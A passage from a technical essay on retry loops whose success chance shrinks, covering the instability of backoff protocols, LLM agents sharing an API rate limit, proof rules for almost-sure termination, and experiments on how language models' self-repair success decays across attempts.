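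*Ultimate instability of exponential back-off protocol for acknowledgment-based transmission control* (Aldous, 1987) proved that this decline happens at every positive arrival rate. The proof sorts waiting messages into bins by number of collisions. In a jammed channel, bin k fills up until it holds about λ2^k messages. Each is sent with probability 2^(−k) in each slot, so every full bin adds about λ sends per slot. New bins keep filling, each taking about twice as long as the one before, so the number of sends per slot grows like log t. Aldous showed that with positive probability the channel stays this busy in every slot from some point on, so the long-run share of slots that deliver a message is zero.

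### No backoff rule is stable

Aldous conjectured in the same year that every backoff rule is unstable at every positive arrival rate. A rule is *stable* if a channel that starts empty becomes empty again with probability one and the expected time until it does is finite. A rule can be unstable because the backlog may never clear or because clearing it takes infinitely long on average. In either case, infinitely many messages may still get through. The same distinction separates a retry loop that may run forever from one that ends with probability one after an infinite expected number of attempts.

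The conjecture took almost forty years to prove. In 2004 Goldberg and three colleagues showed that no backoff rule is stable at arrival rates of 0.42 or more. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2022), in *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates*, proved instability at every arrival rate for most rules, including all those in which the chance of sending never rises after a collision. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2026), in *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols*, proved the remaining cases.

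The hard cases were rules under which the channel repeatedly goes quiet. Under one such rule, a station sends with probability 1/2 for some ranges of k and 10^(−k) for others, with each range much longer than the last. At the start of a 10^(−k) range, the waiting messages all tend to collect in one bin, where their stations hardly ever send. The channel is then almost silent, and a new message gets through easily. Aldous's argument fails here because it depends on the number of sends staying high.

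For rules with infinitely many of these quiet bins, the 2026 proof uses the possible delay of one new message. Suppose a station in a given bin waits W slots on average before sending. The proof shows that, for infinitely many bins with W growing without limit, a new message has a probability of at least about W^(−6/7) of reaching the bin. The message then waits about W slots there, so this possibility alone adds at least about W^(1/7) slots to the expected time until the channel is empty. Because W^(1/7) also grows without limit, that expected time is infinite. The loop with p_n = 1/(n + 1) has an infinite average for the same reason.

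Two questions remain open. The first is whether the backlog has a positive chance of never clearing under every rule, which Goldberg and Lapinskas did not show. Their theorem also covers only backoff, in which a station's chance of sending depends only on its number of collisions. The second question is therefore whether any method that lets a station use its own history more freely is stable. Massoulié's slides give the conjecture that none is, whereas Iain MacPhee, according to Goldberg, conjectured that some method is.

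### Why Ethernet works anyway

Ethernet does not meet several assumptions of Kelly's model. Its stations discard a message after 16 failed attempts, and a rule of this kind makes any backoff protocol stable, but some messages are lost. The original Ethernet also had at most 1,024 stations, each of which queued its messages and sent only the one at the front. Chlebus reports an experiment with 120 stations in which the network used nearly 98% of its capacity under a very heavy artificial load.

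Limiting the number of stations gives each attempt a minimum chance of success. If ten ALOHA stations have queues and each sends with probability 0.1, an attempt succeeds when the other nine stay silent, so its chance of success is at least 0.9^9, or about 0.39. Massoulié shows that this system is stable if fewer than 0.387 messages arrive per slot, spread evenly over the stations. Queues can also reverse the ranking of backoff rules. Goldberg cites a result by Håstad, Leighton and Rogoff that polynomial backoff with queues is stable at every arrival rate below 1, while binary exponential backoff with many queues is unstable above 1/2.

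If every station knows the backlog N and sends with probability 1/N, slotted ALOHA is stable up to an arrival rate of 1/e, even with infinitely many stations. Massoulié adds that stations can estimate N well enough by listening to the channel, raising their estimate after a collision and lowering it after a silent slot.

### Agents behind one rate limit

Language-model agents share a channel when they call the same provider's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. Goldberg and Lapinskas give a similar example, an overloaded cloud server whose users know only whether their own requests are getting through. Both Amazon's cloud service and Google Drive advise such users to apply exponential backoff.

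If an agent has its own quota that resets every minute, and it waits for the reset before retrying, each retry is as likely to succeed as the first request, however many have failed. If that chance is at least 0.9, the loop ends with probability one and takes at most about 1.11 attempts on average.

But OpenAI applies its rate limits to whole organisations, so a company's agents compete with one another. How they fare in an overload depends on how the provider counts requests. Suppose first that it accepts 60 requests each minute, chosen at random, and rejects the rest. Each minute 90 new agents start, and every agent tries once a minute until it succeeds. In the first minute 60 of 90 requests succeed, in the second 60 of 120, and in the third 60 of 150. An agent that started in the first minute has success chances of 2/3, 2/4, 2/5 and so on, or 2/(n + 2) on attempt n, and needs 2 attempts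 on average. If 120 new agents start each minute instead, the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the expected number of attempts is infinite.

The provider in this example serves 60 requests a minute however many it rejects, but OpenAI also counts failed requests towards its limits. Suppose a provider rejects a request whenever it has received 60 or more others, including rejected ones, in the previous 60 seconds. If the agents together send requests at random times, the probability that a request gets through is 0.48 at 60 requests a minute, 0.009 at 80, and about 0.000006 at 100. As in ALOHA, the chance falls exponentially with the number of senders. If new agents keep starting while the old ones keep retrying, the chances of success have a finite sum, and some agents never get an answer.

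OpenAI's advice matches several remedies for shared channels. If the error message includes a Retry-After header, which states how long to wait, the client should wait at least that long. The header adds some of the central control that ALOHA lacked, because the provider, unlike an agent, can see the total load. Without the header, the client should use exponential backoff with *jitter*, a small random addition to each delay that keeps agents rejected at the same moment from all returning together. OpenAI also recommends limiting both the number of retries and the total time spent on them. Its official software libraries already retry some errors, so a developer who adds another loop multiplies the requests. If the library tries three times and the developer's loop calls it five times, one failing task can send 15 requests.

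OpenAI's instructions are stricter when a sudden rise in traffic overloads a model. The client should return to its original request rate, hold it steady for at least 15 minutes and only then increase it gradually. A company can do this only if it controls the combined rate of its agents, for example by sending all their requests through one queue.

### The price of doubling the delay

Backoff also has a cost for the client that uses it, even when nobody else is on the channel. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the client waits 1 second after the first failure, 2 after the second, 4 after the third and so on. The loop ends with probability one after 1/p attempts on average. The k-th wait lasts 2^(k−1) seconds and happens with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected total wait in seconds is

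(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² + 4(1 − p)³ + ⋯

Each term is 2(1 − p) times the one before. If p is above 1/2, this factor is below 1 and the expected wait is (1 − p)/(2p − 1) seconds, which is 2 seconds for p = 0.6 and 24.5 seconds for p = 0.51. If p is 1/2 or less, the terms do not shrink and the expected wait is infinite.

With p = 0.3, for example, about half of all runs succeed within two attempts and wait at most a second. But 1.4% of runs fail 12 times and wait at least 4,095 seconds, or 68 minutes. The probability of each further failure is multiplied by 0.7 while the delay doubles, so the expected wait is infinite. Multiplying the delay by 1.4 instead of 2 would reduce the expected wait to 35 seconds, and doubling it up to a maximum of 60 seconds would reduce it to 28. Stopping after ten attempts would reduce it to about 34 seconds, but 2.8% of runs would then end without success.

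These figures assume that waiting does not improve the chance of success. Doubling the delay works much better during an outage, when every attempt fails until the service recovers and the next one succeeds. If the outage lasts T seconds, the client succeeds after a total wait of at most 2T + 1 seconds, and an hour-long outage takes only 13 attempts. A longer pause does not help a coding agent whose patch has failed its tests, so a program that doubles the delay after failed tests, as it does after rate-limit errors, can wait for hours without making the next patch more likely to pass.

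## Program proofs for loops whose exit chance shrinks

Computer scientists try to prove that such loops end by examining one pass through the program's loop at a time, without working out S_n for the whole run. For a loop without randomness, the standard method is to find a *variant*, a whole number computed from the program's variables that goes down on every pass and can't go below zero. In a countdown from 10, the counter is a variant. A retry loop usually has no variant, because a failed attempt may leave it no closer to the end. A proof therefore has to account for the probability of progress.

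### The zero-one law

Sergiu Hart, Micha Sharir and Amir Pnueli laid the groundwork for such proofs in the early 1980s. Under their zero-one law, a program ends with probability one if its chance of eventually ending is at least some fixed positive number ε from every state. A program's *state* is everything that affects how it continues, such as the values of its variables. McIver and Morgan (2016) explain in *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs* that the law holds for any number of states.

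Suppose a loop ends with probability at least ε > 0 from every state it can reach. Let u be the probability that a run from a given state never ends. Such a run must still be going after n steps and then continue forever from the state it has reached. If a run is still going after n steps, it continues forever with probability at most 1 − ε, so u is at most (1 − ε) times the probability that the run is still going after n steps. As n grows, that probability falls to u, which gives u ≤ (1 − ε)u. Since ε is positive, u must be zero, so the loop ends with probability one.

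For a loop with finitely many states, the law makes termination easy to check. Suppose there are K states in which the loop is still running, and from each of them some sequence of possible steps leads to the end. The shortest such sequence has at most K steps, so if every possible step has probability at least q, the loop ends within K steps with probability at least q^K, which can serve as ε. Whether the loop ends with probability one therefore depends only on which steps are possible, not on how likely they are. Lowering a step's probability from 0.3 to 0.0003 makes the loop slower, but it still ends with probability one.

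The law still holds with infinitely many states, but its premise is about the chance of eventually ending, which is what we want to find out. The program text gives only the chance of ending on the next attempt. A positive lower bound on that chance is enough to apply the law, but some loops end without one. The loop with p_n = 1/(n + 1) eventually ends with probability one from every state, even though its chance of ending on the next attempt approaches zero. The loop with p_n = 1/(n + 1)² has no positive lower bound either, but it runs forever with probability 1/2, so checking only for such a bound can't distinguish the two loops.

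### A bounded context window

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible contexts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of the same length, there are about 10^500,000 of them. If the next attempt depends only on the context, the loop has finitely many states. It then ends with probability one if success is possible from every context it can reach, either on the next attempt or after more failures.

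This condition can fail. A model that samples its tokens at random normally gives every token a positive probability, so it could write a correct patch from any context. But many programs discard the least likely tokens before sampling, and some always take the most likely token, which means the context determines the reply. If the check also always responds the same way to the same patch, a loop that keeps failing must eventually return to an earlier context and then repeat the same attempts forever.

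The check must also accept at least one answer the model can write. If the agent's files or notes affect its attempts and can grow without limit, the loop has infinitely many states, no matter how small the window is.

Even when the argument applies, the floor may be tiny. If a correct patch has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each a probability of at least one in a million, the success chance is at least 10^(−6000), and the expected number of attempts is at most 10^6000.

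A loop with a bounded context window can be certain to end but still take many attempts. Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 and each failure in the context halves the chance. With an unlimited context, the chances over all attempts add up to 0.6, and about 51% of runs never end. If the window holds only the last ten failures, the chance never falls below 0.3/1,024, or about 0.0003, so the loop ends with probability one. But about 51% of runs fail their first ten attempts, and those runs need about 3,400 more on average.

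### The escaping spline and the captured spline

McIver and Morgan wrote the two loops whose exit chance has no floor as short programs. Each program starts a whole number x at 1 and stops when x is 0. On each pass, the *escaping spline* sets x to 0 with probability 1/(x + 1) and otherwise raises it by one. The *captured spline* uses the probability 1/(x + 1)² instead. In a diagram, the states 1, 2, 3 and so on form a line with an exit at each one.

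Since x goes up by one after every failure, attempt n starts with x = n. The escaping spline is therefore the loop with p_n = 1/(n + 1), and the captured spline is the one with p_n = 1/(n + 1)². We already know from the products of the failure chances that only the first ends with probability one. To prove this from the program text, we need a quantity that we can follow from one pass to the next.

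### A rule for shrinking chances

We calculate that quantity, V, from the state. V is a *supermartingale* if its average value after the next pass is never higher than its value now. The score in the proof of Lévy's lemma was a martingale, the special case in which the average never changes.

McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*, proved that a loop ends with probability one if it has a supermartingale V with two further properties. First, V is positive while the loop is running and zero once it has ended. Second, whenever V has a positive value v, the next pass lowers it by at least d(v) with probability at least p(v). The functions p and d must be positive, non-increasing and defined for every positive number, including those V never takes.

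For any ceiling H, the proof applies the zero-one law to the part of the loop where V is at most H. On each pass, V falls by at least d(H) with probability at least p(H), because neither p nor d is smaller below H than at H. About H/d(H) such falls in a row bring V to zero, and the probability of this is at least some fixed positive number from every state in the range. By the zero-one law, V therefore leaves the range with probability one, either by reaching zero or by rising above H.

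Since V does not rise on average, a run that starts with V = v gets above H with probability at most v/H. If the probability were higher, the runs that get above H would be enough to push the average above v. So the loop ends with probability at least 1 − v/H. H can be arbitrarily large, so the loop ends with probability one.

For the escaping spline, take V = x. After one pass, x is either 0 or x + 1, and its average is

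1/(x + 1) × 0 + x/(x + 1) × (x + 1) = x

so V is a supermartingale whose average doesn't change at all. With probability 1/(x + 1), V falls from x to 0, a drop of at least 1. We can therefore set d(v) = 1 and p(v) = 1/(v + 1), which are positive and non-increasing for every positive v, and the loop ends with probability one. With H = 100, the bound v/H says that x gets above 100 in at most 1% of runs. The exact probability is 1/101.

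### Where the rule breaks on the captured spline

The choice V = x doesn't work for the captured spline, because x rises on average. At x = 1, for example, the loop continues to x = 2 with probability 3/4, so the average after one pass is 1.5. McIver and Morgan use V = 2x/(x + 1) instead. The average after one pass is then

x(x + 2)/(x + 1)² × 2(x + 1)/(x + 2) = 2x/(x + 1)

and V is again a supermartingale with a constant average. An exit lowers it by at least 1, so d(v) = 1 still works. The trouble is with p(v).

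| x | Exit chance, escaping spline | V = x | Exit chance, captured spline | V = 2x/(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.11 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.063 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 10 | 0.0083 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 100 | 0.0001 | 1.98 |

On the captured spline, V approaches 2 but never reaches it, while the exit chance, (2 − v)²/4 when V = v, falls to zero. So p(v) must get arbitrarily close to zero as v approaches 2. Since p is non-increasing, p(2) can't be larger than these values and would have to be zero, but the rule requires it to be positive.

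The rule fails because the proof needs ceilings H far above 2, even though V never takes such values. With a ceiling that high, the range contains every state of the loop. The exit chances there have no positive minimum, so the zero-one law doesn't apply. No other choice of V could succeed, because the rule is correct and half of the runs never end.

Both choices of V come from setting V to 1/S_n after n failures, where S_n is the survival probability. If the next attempt fails, V becomes 1/S_(n+1), and if it succeeds, V becomes 0. The average is therefore (1 − p_(n+1))/S_(n+1), which equals 1/S_n. V grows without limit exactly when S_n tends to zero. So for a loop whose success chances all lie strictly between 0 and 1, this V meets the conditions of the 2018 rule exactly when the sum of those chances diverges.

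### Proving that a loop may run forever

A bounded V can also prove that a loop ends with probability less than one. V must be positive while the loop is running, zero at the end, and constant on average. McIver and colleagues derive this test from a theorem on random processes that David Blackwell published in 1955.

On the captured spline, V starts at 1, so its average over all runs is still 1 after any number of passes. Runs that have ended contribute 0 to this average, and the others contribute less than 2 each, so more than half of all runs are always still going. In general, the probability of never ending is at least the starting value of V divided by its upper bound. If the captured spline starts at x = 3, where V = 3/2, that probability is at least 3/4, which is its exact value.

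The escaping spline shows why V has to be bounded. After n failures, 1 in n + 1 runs is still going, and its V is n + 1. The average of V over all runs therefore stays at 1, even though the share of surviving runs tends to zero.

Adding up the success chances is easier for the two splines. The 2018 rule is more useful when the state can get better as well as worse, because S_n may then have no simple formula. McIver and Morgan analyse two random walks that we can read as loops of this kind. Suppose a program has x bugs, and each repair attempt removes one with probability 1/3 or adds one with probability 2/3. The loop ends when no bugs are left. The function V = 2 − 2^(1−x) is constant on average and stays below 2, so the probability that a run never ends is at least V/2. This bound is 1/2 for a program with one bug and 31/32, or about 97%, for a program with five.

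Suppose an attempt adds a bug with probability (x + 1)/(2x + 1) when x bugs remain, and otherwise removes one. The chance of adding a bug is again 2/3 when there is one bug, but falls to 0.502 when there are 100. This loop ends with probability one, although every attempt is more likely to add a bug than to remove one. The proof uses V = 1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/x, which each attempt leaves unchanged on average and which grows without limit as x grows. Each attempt lowers V by 1/x with probability at least 1/3.

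### An adversary with promised minimum chances

So far we have assumed that the program text gives the exact probabilities. With a language model in the loop, nobody knows the success chance after every history. Program verifiers handle this with *demonic choice*, a choice in a program that they assume an adversary makes in the worst possible way. The 2018 rule allows demonic choice as long as the rule's conditions hold whatever the adversary picks.

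Suppose an adversary can set the success chance of each attempt in a retry loop after seeing everything that has happened so far, as long as attempt n succeeds with probability at least e_n, where every e_n is below 1. The loop is then guaranteed to end with probability one exactly when e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + ⋯ diverges.

If the sum of the guaranteed minimum exit chances diverges, the loop ends with probability one. This follows from Borel's 1912 theorem on chances that stay above a lower bound after every history. If the sum converges, the adversary can set every chance to its minimum, and some runs never end.

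When every e_n is positive, the 2018 rule gives the same guarantee. After n failures, let V be the reciprocal of (1 − e_1)⋯(1 − e_n). V stays constant on average if the adversary sets the next chance to its minimum and falls on average if the chance is higher, so the same function covers every adversary.

The loop ends with probability one if infinitely many attempts each have at least some fixed chance e > 0 of success, even if all the others are certain to fail. Guaranteeing only that every attempt has a positive chance is not enough, because the adversary could choose the chances 2^(−n), whose sum converges. If every hundredth attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.05, the expected number of attempts is at most 2,000. If the same guarantee covers only attempts 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the loop still ends with probability one, but the expected number of attempts can be infinite, because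 the gap between these attempts doubles each time while the probability that the loop is still running may fall by only 5%.

The adversary may even decide when the good attempts come, provided that every endless run would contain infinitely many of them. The success chances in such a run sum to infinity, so by Lévy's lemma endless runs have probability zero. There may be no limit on how long a run waits for its next good attempt.

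Demonic choice can also affect how much work a failure creates. McIver and colleagues describe a procedure that ends immediately with probability 1/2. Otherwise it calls itself once, and an adversary may add a second call. The procedure ends with probability one, because even with two calls each time, the number of unfinished calls is as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. If the procedure instead calls itself twice and the adversary may add a third, it ends with probability only about 0.618 in the worst case. This is the smallest positive solution of z = 1/2 + z³/2, since in that case the procedure ends either immediately or when all three calls do.

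### Error credits

Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues (2024), in *Error Credits*, prove termination using *error credits*. A credit of ε allows the program to fail to end with probability at most ε. At each random step, the person writing the proof gives each possible outcome its own credit, so that their probability-weighted average equals the credit before the step. An outcome with a credit of 1 needs no further proof, because every program fails with probability at most 1. If the proof works for every positive starting credit, however small, the loop ends with probability one.

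A successful attempt in a retry loop needs no credit, so the proof can assign all of it to the failure case. With a constant success chance of 0.3, each failure multiplies the credit by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a starting credit of 0.001 passes 1 after 20 failures. This proves that the loop has at most a 0.001 chance of lasting longer than 20 attempts.

On the escaping spline, the first failure multiplies the credit by 2, the second by 3/2 and the third by 4/3. After n failures the credit has grown by a factor of n + 1, so a credit of 0.01 reaches 1 after 99 failures, and any smaller positive credit also reaches 1 eventually. Aguirre and colleagues used this argument to prove that the loop ends with probability one.

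For the captured spline, the same method gives factors of 4/3, 9/8, 16/15 and so on, and their product never reaches 2. A credit that starts at 0.01 therefore always stays below 0.02, and the proof can't be completed unless the starting credit is above 1/2. In all these loops, the credit after n failures is the starting credit divided by S_n, so it grows as the V from the recipe does.

The method also works for programs that pass functions to other functions or change shared memory, and Aguirre and colleagues checked their results with the proof assistant Coq. One of their rules lets a proof assume that a lucky sequence of random draws will eventually occur. The sequence may depend on the earlier draws, but its length must have a fixed upper limit. Without the limit, the lucky sequence could become less and less likely as the program ran, as the exit does on the captured spline. Aguirre and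 colleagues left open whether error credits can express all of the 2018 rule.

### Rules that cover every terminating loop

A proof rule is *sound* if it never proves a false statement, and *complete* if it can prove every true one. The rule that requires a fixed chance of progress and a bounded variant is sound, but complete only for programs with finitely many states. It can't prove that a random walk ends when it moves a counter up or down by one with equal probability, because the minimum number of steps to reach zero grows with the counter and has no upper bound. The 2018 rule can prove this using the counter as V, but its authors didn't know whether it was complete and came to believe that it was not.

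Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, proved that it is. They also gave their own rule, which is often easier to use, and described the result as solving a 40-year-old open problem. Both rules cover demonic choice, provided the adversary has only finitely many options at each step.

Their own rule uses two functions: a supermartingale V, which measures how unlikely the loop is to reach a state, and a whole-number function U, which measures how many steps that state is from the end. Wherever V is below a given ceiling, U must be bounded and must fall with at least some fixed positive probability.

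One of their examples shows why two functions are easier to find than one. A program starts with x = 2 and tosses a coin repeatedly. Each tail changes x to 2^x, so x goes from 2 to 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. At the first head, the program stops tossing and counts down from x to zero. It clearly ends with probability one, and U can be the length of the shortest path to the end. The 2018 rule instead needs a single function that falls at every step of the countdown, however long, and does not rise on average while x is growing.

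To show that their rule is complete, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana number the states of a loop that ends with probability one. From any given state, the chance of ever reaching a state numbered n or higher tends to zero as n grows. They sum these chances over a sequence of values of n that grows fast enough to keep the sum finite, and use the total as V. This proves that a suitable V exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ends with probability one, so people or search tools still have to find V case by case.

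*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) extends the 2024 rule to properties of programs that are meant to run forever, for instance that a server which keeps receiving requests also keeps answering them. The 2024 rule also does not cover programs that draw values from continuous distributions, such as random waiting times. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (Labbadi, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives a sound and complete rule for these programs and uses it to prove that queues empty with probability one in several models of servers whose clients time out and retry.

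Small changes to such rules can make them unsound. Labbadi and colleagues report that an earlier rule, by Majumdar and other coauthors, is unsound because it let the required amount and probability of progress depend on the supermartingale instead of the variant.

They also analyse a "backoff walk", in which the chance of moving halves with each level. A number x starts at 1, and the goal is to bring it to 0 or below. On each pass, x either stays the same or changes by a random amount. The probability of a change is 1/2 if x is at most 1, 1/4 if x is between 1 and 2, and so on. The walk still reaches its goal with probability one. Even at x = 10, where the chance of moving is only 1 in 1,024, a pass without a move leaves x unchanged, so the next pass has the same chance of moving and a move eventually comes. In the retry loop with p_n = 2^(−n), however, every failure halves the chance of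 the next success, and 29% of runs never end.

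## Measurements of models that retry with their errors in view

When a language model repairs its own program, its chance of success seems to shrink by a roughly constant factor with each failure, like the chances 2^(−n). Adnan and Kuhn (2025) reported this pattern in *The Debugging Decay Index* for most of the 18 models they tested. If it continued forever, the chances would have a finite sum and some repair loops would never end. But their data cover only six attempts per problem, and later experiments have given conflicting results on whether the errors in the model's context cause the decline.

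### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each model wrote a program and, if it failed the tests, tried to repair it up to five times. For every attempt, they divided the number of problems solved by the number still unsolved when the attempt began. They called this share the attempt's normalised effectiveness and fitted it with the curve

E(t) = E_0 e^(−λt)

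where t = 0 is the first attempt, t = 1 the first repair, and so on. E_0 is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, and λ is the decay rate. With λ = 0.69, each attempt is half as effective as the one before.

The fitted λ ranged from 0.12 for llama2:7b to 1.33 for gpt-3.5-turbo. ("7b" means the model has seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) Adnan and Kuhn rated each fit by R², which is 1 when the curve passes through every point. Thirteen fits were excellent, with R² of at least 0.9, and one was good. The three poor ones were for llama2:7b, codellama:7b and gpt-4-1106-preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 94% of the problems at the first attempt and essentially all the rest at the second, so there were too few points to fit a curve.

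Their main finding is that most models lose 60 to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. This roughly matches the fitted curves, in which nine of the 17 models with a curve have lost 60 to 80% by t = 2, and five have lost 84 to 93%. A peer-reviewed version, *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025), reports the same finding.

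Normalised effectiveness is a success chance in the sense of p_n, because its denominator is the number of problems that reach the attempt, as the pseudocode in the appendix to *The Debugging Decay Index* confirms. But normalised effectiveness is the p_n of a loop that starts with a random HumanEval problem, not the success chance on any particular problem. It can fall merely because the easy problems are solved first.

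The curve also covers two different tasks, since the model writes a program from a description at t = 0 and repairs a failed one from t = 1 on. Some of the drop from t = 0 to t = 1 may come from this change. The later points can also be based on very few problems. For example, phi4:14b solved 137 of the 164 problems on its first attempt, so its five repair attempts together covered only the remaining 27, of which it solved 16. Before fitting the curve, Adnan and Kuhn also removed any attempt at which a model solved no problems.

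The measure comes from an earlier system called PyCapsule. In *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025) tested PyCapsule with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and found an exponential fall there too. PyCapsule shows the model only the problem, its latest failed program and the error message, however many attempts have failed, so an accumulation of old errors can't explain the fall.

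### Clean restarts within six attempts

If old errors make a model less likely to succeed, removing them should help. Adnan and Kuhn tested this with clean restarts, which delete the conversation and give the model only the original problem. They restarted when the fitted curve had fallen by 50% or 80% from its starting value, which happens at t = ln 2/λ and t = ln 5/λ, and rounded these times up. For llama3.1:8b, with λ = 1.11, this gives t = 1 and t = 2.

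Restarted and continued runs each had six attempts in total, so extra attempts can't explain the gains. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | λ | No restart | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codegemma:7b | 0.93 | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| codestral:22b | 0.34 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| deepseek-coder-v2:16b | 0.97 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| devstral:24b | 0.64 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
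| granite3.3:8b | 0.95 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| llama3.1:8b | 1.11 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| mistral:instruct | 0.53 | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| phi4:14b | 0.77 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| qwen2.5-coder | 0.46 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

The largest gain was for llama3.1:8b, which went from 119 solved problems to 135. (Adnan and Kuhn's text gives 82.8%, but 135 of 164 is 82.3%, as in their table.) All nine models improved with the later restart, but codestral:22b and devstral:24b each solved one problem fewer with the earlier restart than without one.

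Differences of one or two problems could easily be due to chance, but the gains of 13 to 16 problems for three of the models are harder to attribute to it. However, Adnan and Kuhn chose the restart times from curves fitted to the same 164 problems, so the gains might be smaller on new ones.

### Repairing a program or writing a new one

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested the extreme version of this idea, restarting after every failure. The test used 378 Python tasks and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. After a failed first attempt, each model had up to eight retries. In one condition it received only the original prompt again. In the others it also received its failed program, with either only a notice that the program was wrong or the failing input and the expected and actual outputs.

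The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, failed 164 tasks at first. It later solved 69 of them when each retry started from scratch, but only 46 when it saw its failed program, whether or not it also saw the test output. The 3-billion-parameter model also did better when it started from scratch. At 7 billion parameters, the results were too close to tell which condition was better.

Seeing a failed program seems to hurt because the model tends to write it again. Between 33 and 68% of these retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% of fresh ones. The longer prompt doesn't seem to be the cause. When Verma added two correct solutions to other tasks instead of the failed program, the models did about as well as with nothing added. The harm was greatest for models with poor first attempts. Seeing the failed program lowered a small DeepSeek model's score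 by 13.8 percentage points and the largest Qwen model's by only 1.9.

Fresh attempts had diminishing returns too. In every condition, about half of the total gain came from the first two retries, and the seventh added almost nothing. A fresh attempt uses the same prompt and the same random sampling each time, so its chance of success on a given task can't fall. The fall in the average must come from the changing mix of unsolved tasks. An experiment can therefore produce a curve like Adnan and Kuhn's even if the model never sees an error.

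An experiment with a simulated robot arm suggests the same about old programs, but also shows that added text can help. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, studied models that control the arm by writing programs. They took 252 programs by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder that had failed to lift or stack cubes, and allowed five retries for each, resetting the scene every time.

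| What the model received on a retry | Failures solved within five retries |
|---|---|
| The original task only | 68.3% |
| Instructions chosen to match the failure | 85.3% |
| Instructions chosen for a different failure | 86.1% |
| The same instructions for every failure on a task | 86.1% |
| Matching instructions and the failed program, to edit | 21.4% |

The instructions were short rules such as "grasp the object before lifting it". They helped whether or not they matched what had gone wrong, so the benefit seems to have come from general advice about the task rather than a diagnosis of the error. Asking the model to edit the failed program lowered performance by much more than the instructions had raised it. That condition both showed the model the old program and changed the request, so the experiment can't separate the harm caused by each.

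Advice can also be wrong for a particular task. One task required the model to pick up a nut by its rim, but the standard instructions were to grasp objects at the centre. The model recovered from 82.5% of failures with these instructions and 97.5% without them.

These results don't show that every model should ignore its failures. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, gpt-5.4-mini did at least as well with a transcript of its failed session as without one. Its retries started from the original code, whereas those in Aphale and Singh's editing condition started from the failed program. A model can use a transcript to see which approach to avoid without having to start from the failed program.

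### Wrong answers earlier in the conversation

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes a more controlled test of how a model's earlier errors affect its later answers. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word in it a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word and must add its value to a running total and report the result. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and almost all the models tested got the first turn right.

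The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an earlier error forward didn't lower the score.

Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers earlier in the conversation rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Larger models lost less accuracy over long conversations, but earlier errors still reduced their accuracy. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 if all earlier answers were correct, but did worse as the errors increased. One possible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

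Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the answer right rather than to continue the pattern. They also work out each turn from scratch, and their written reasoning rarely relied on past answers.

Gemma3 12B, which did not reason before answering, became more accurate as older turns were removed from its context. This works for a running total because the next answer depends only on the last total and the new word, but it could fail in a task that needs information from much earlier turns. Telling models to check their previous answers was less reliable, because the checks took up space in the context and sometimes introduced new mistakes.

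In this experiment, the model moves on to a new step after a wrong total, and nobody tells it that the total was wrong. In a retry loop, it would learn of the error and attempt the same step again. The results therefore give a reason why p_n might fall, but they do not measure p_n.

The researchers also examined records of failed agents in three more realistic tests and judged that between 20 and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. In one, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This is closer to a retry loop, but the researchers judged only failed runs and did not compare them with runs in which the agent had a clean history.

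### Irrelevant text and repeated errors

A failed attempt adds both length and mistakes to the context. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separated the effects of the two using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that did not reason before answering. The model processed 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to output the record's number, the sum of two integers, and whether the record's code had appeared before.

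Without added text, the model never lost count in 20 runs of 400 records. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. A repeat on another computer gave the same result. The model's addition was hardly affected, so a single overall score could have hidden the counting failures.

To test the effect of an error alone, Serval changed one of the model's earlier counts to a number 10 too high and added no other text. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two records. With the irrelevant text, 15 of 20 runs lost count without reminders, and none did with an exact reminder before each message.

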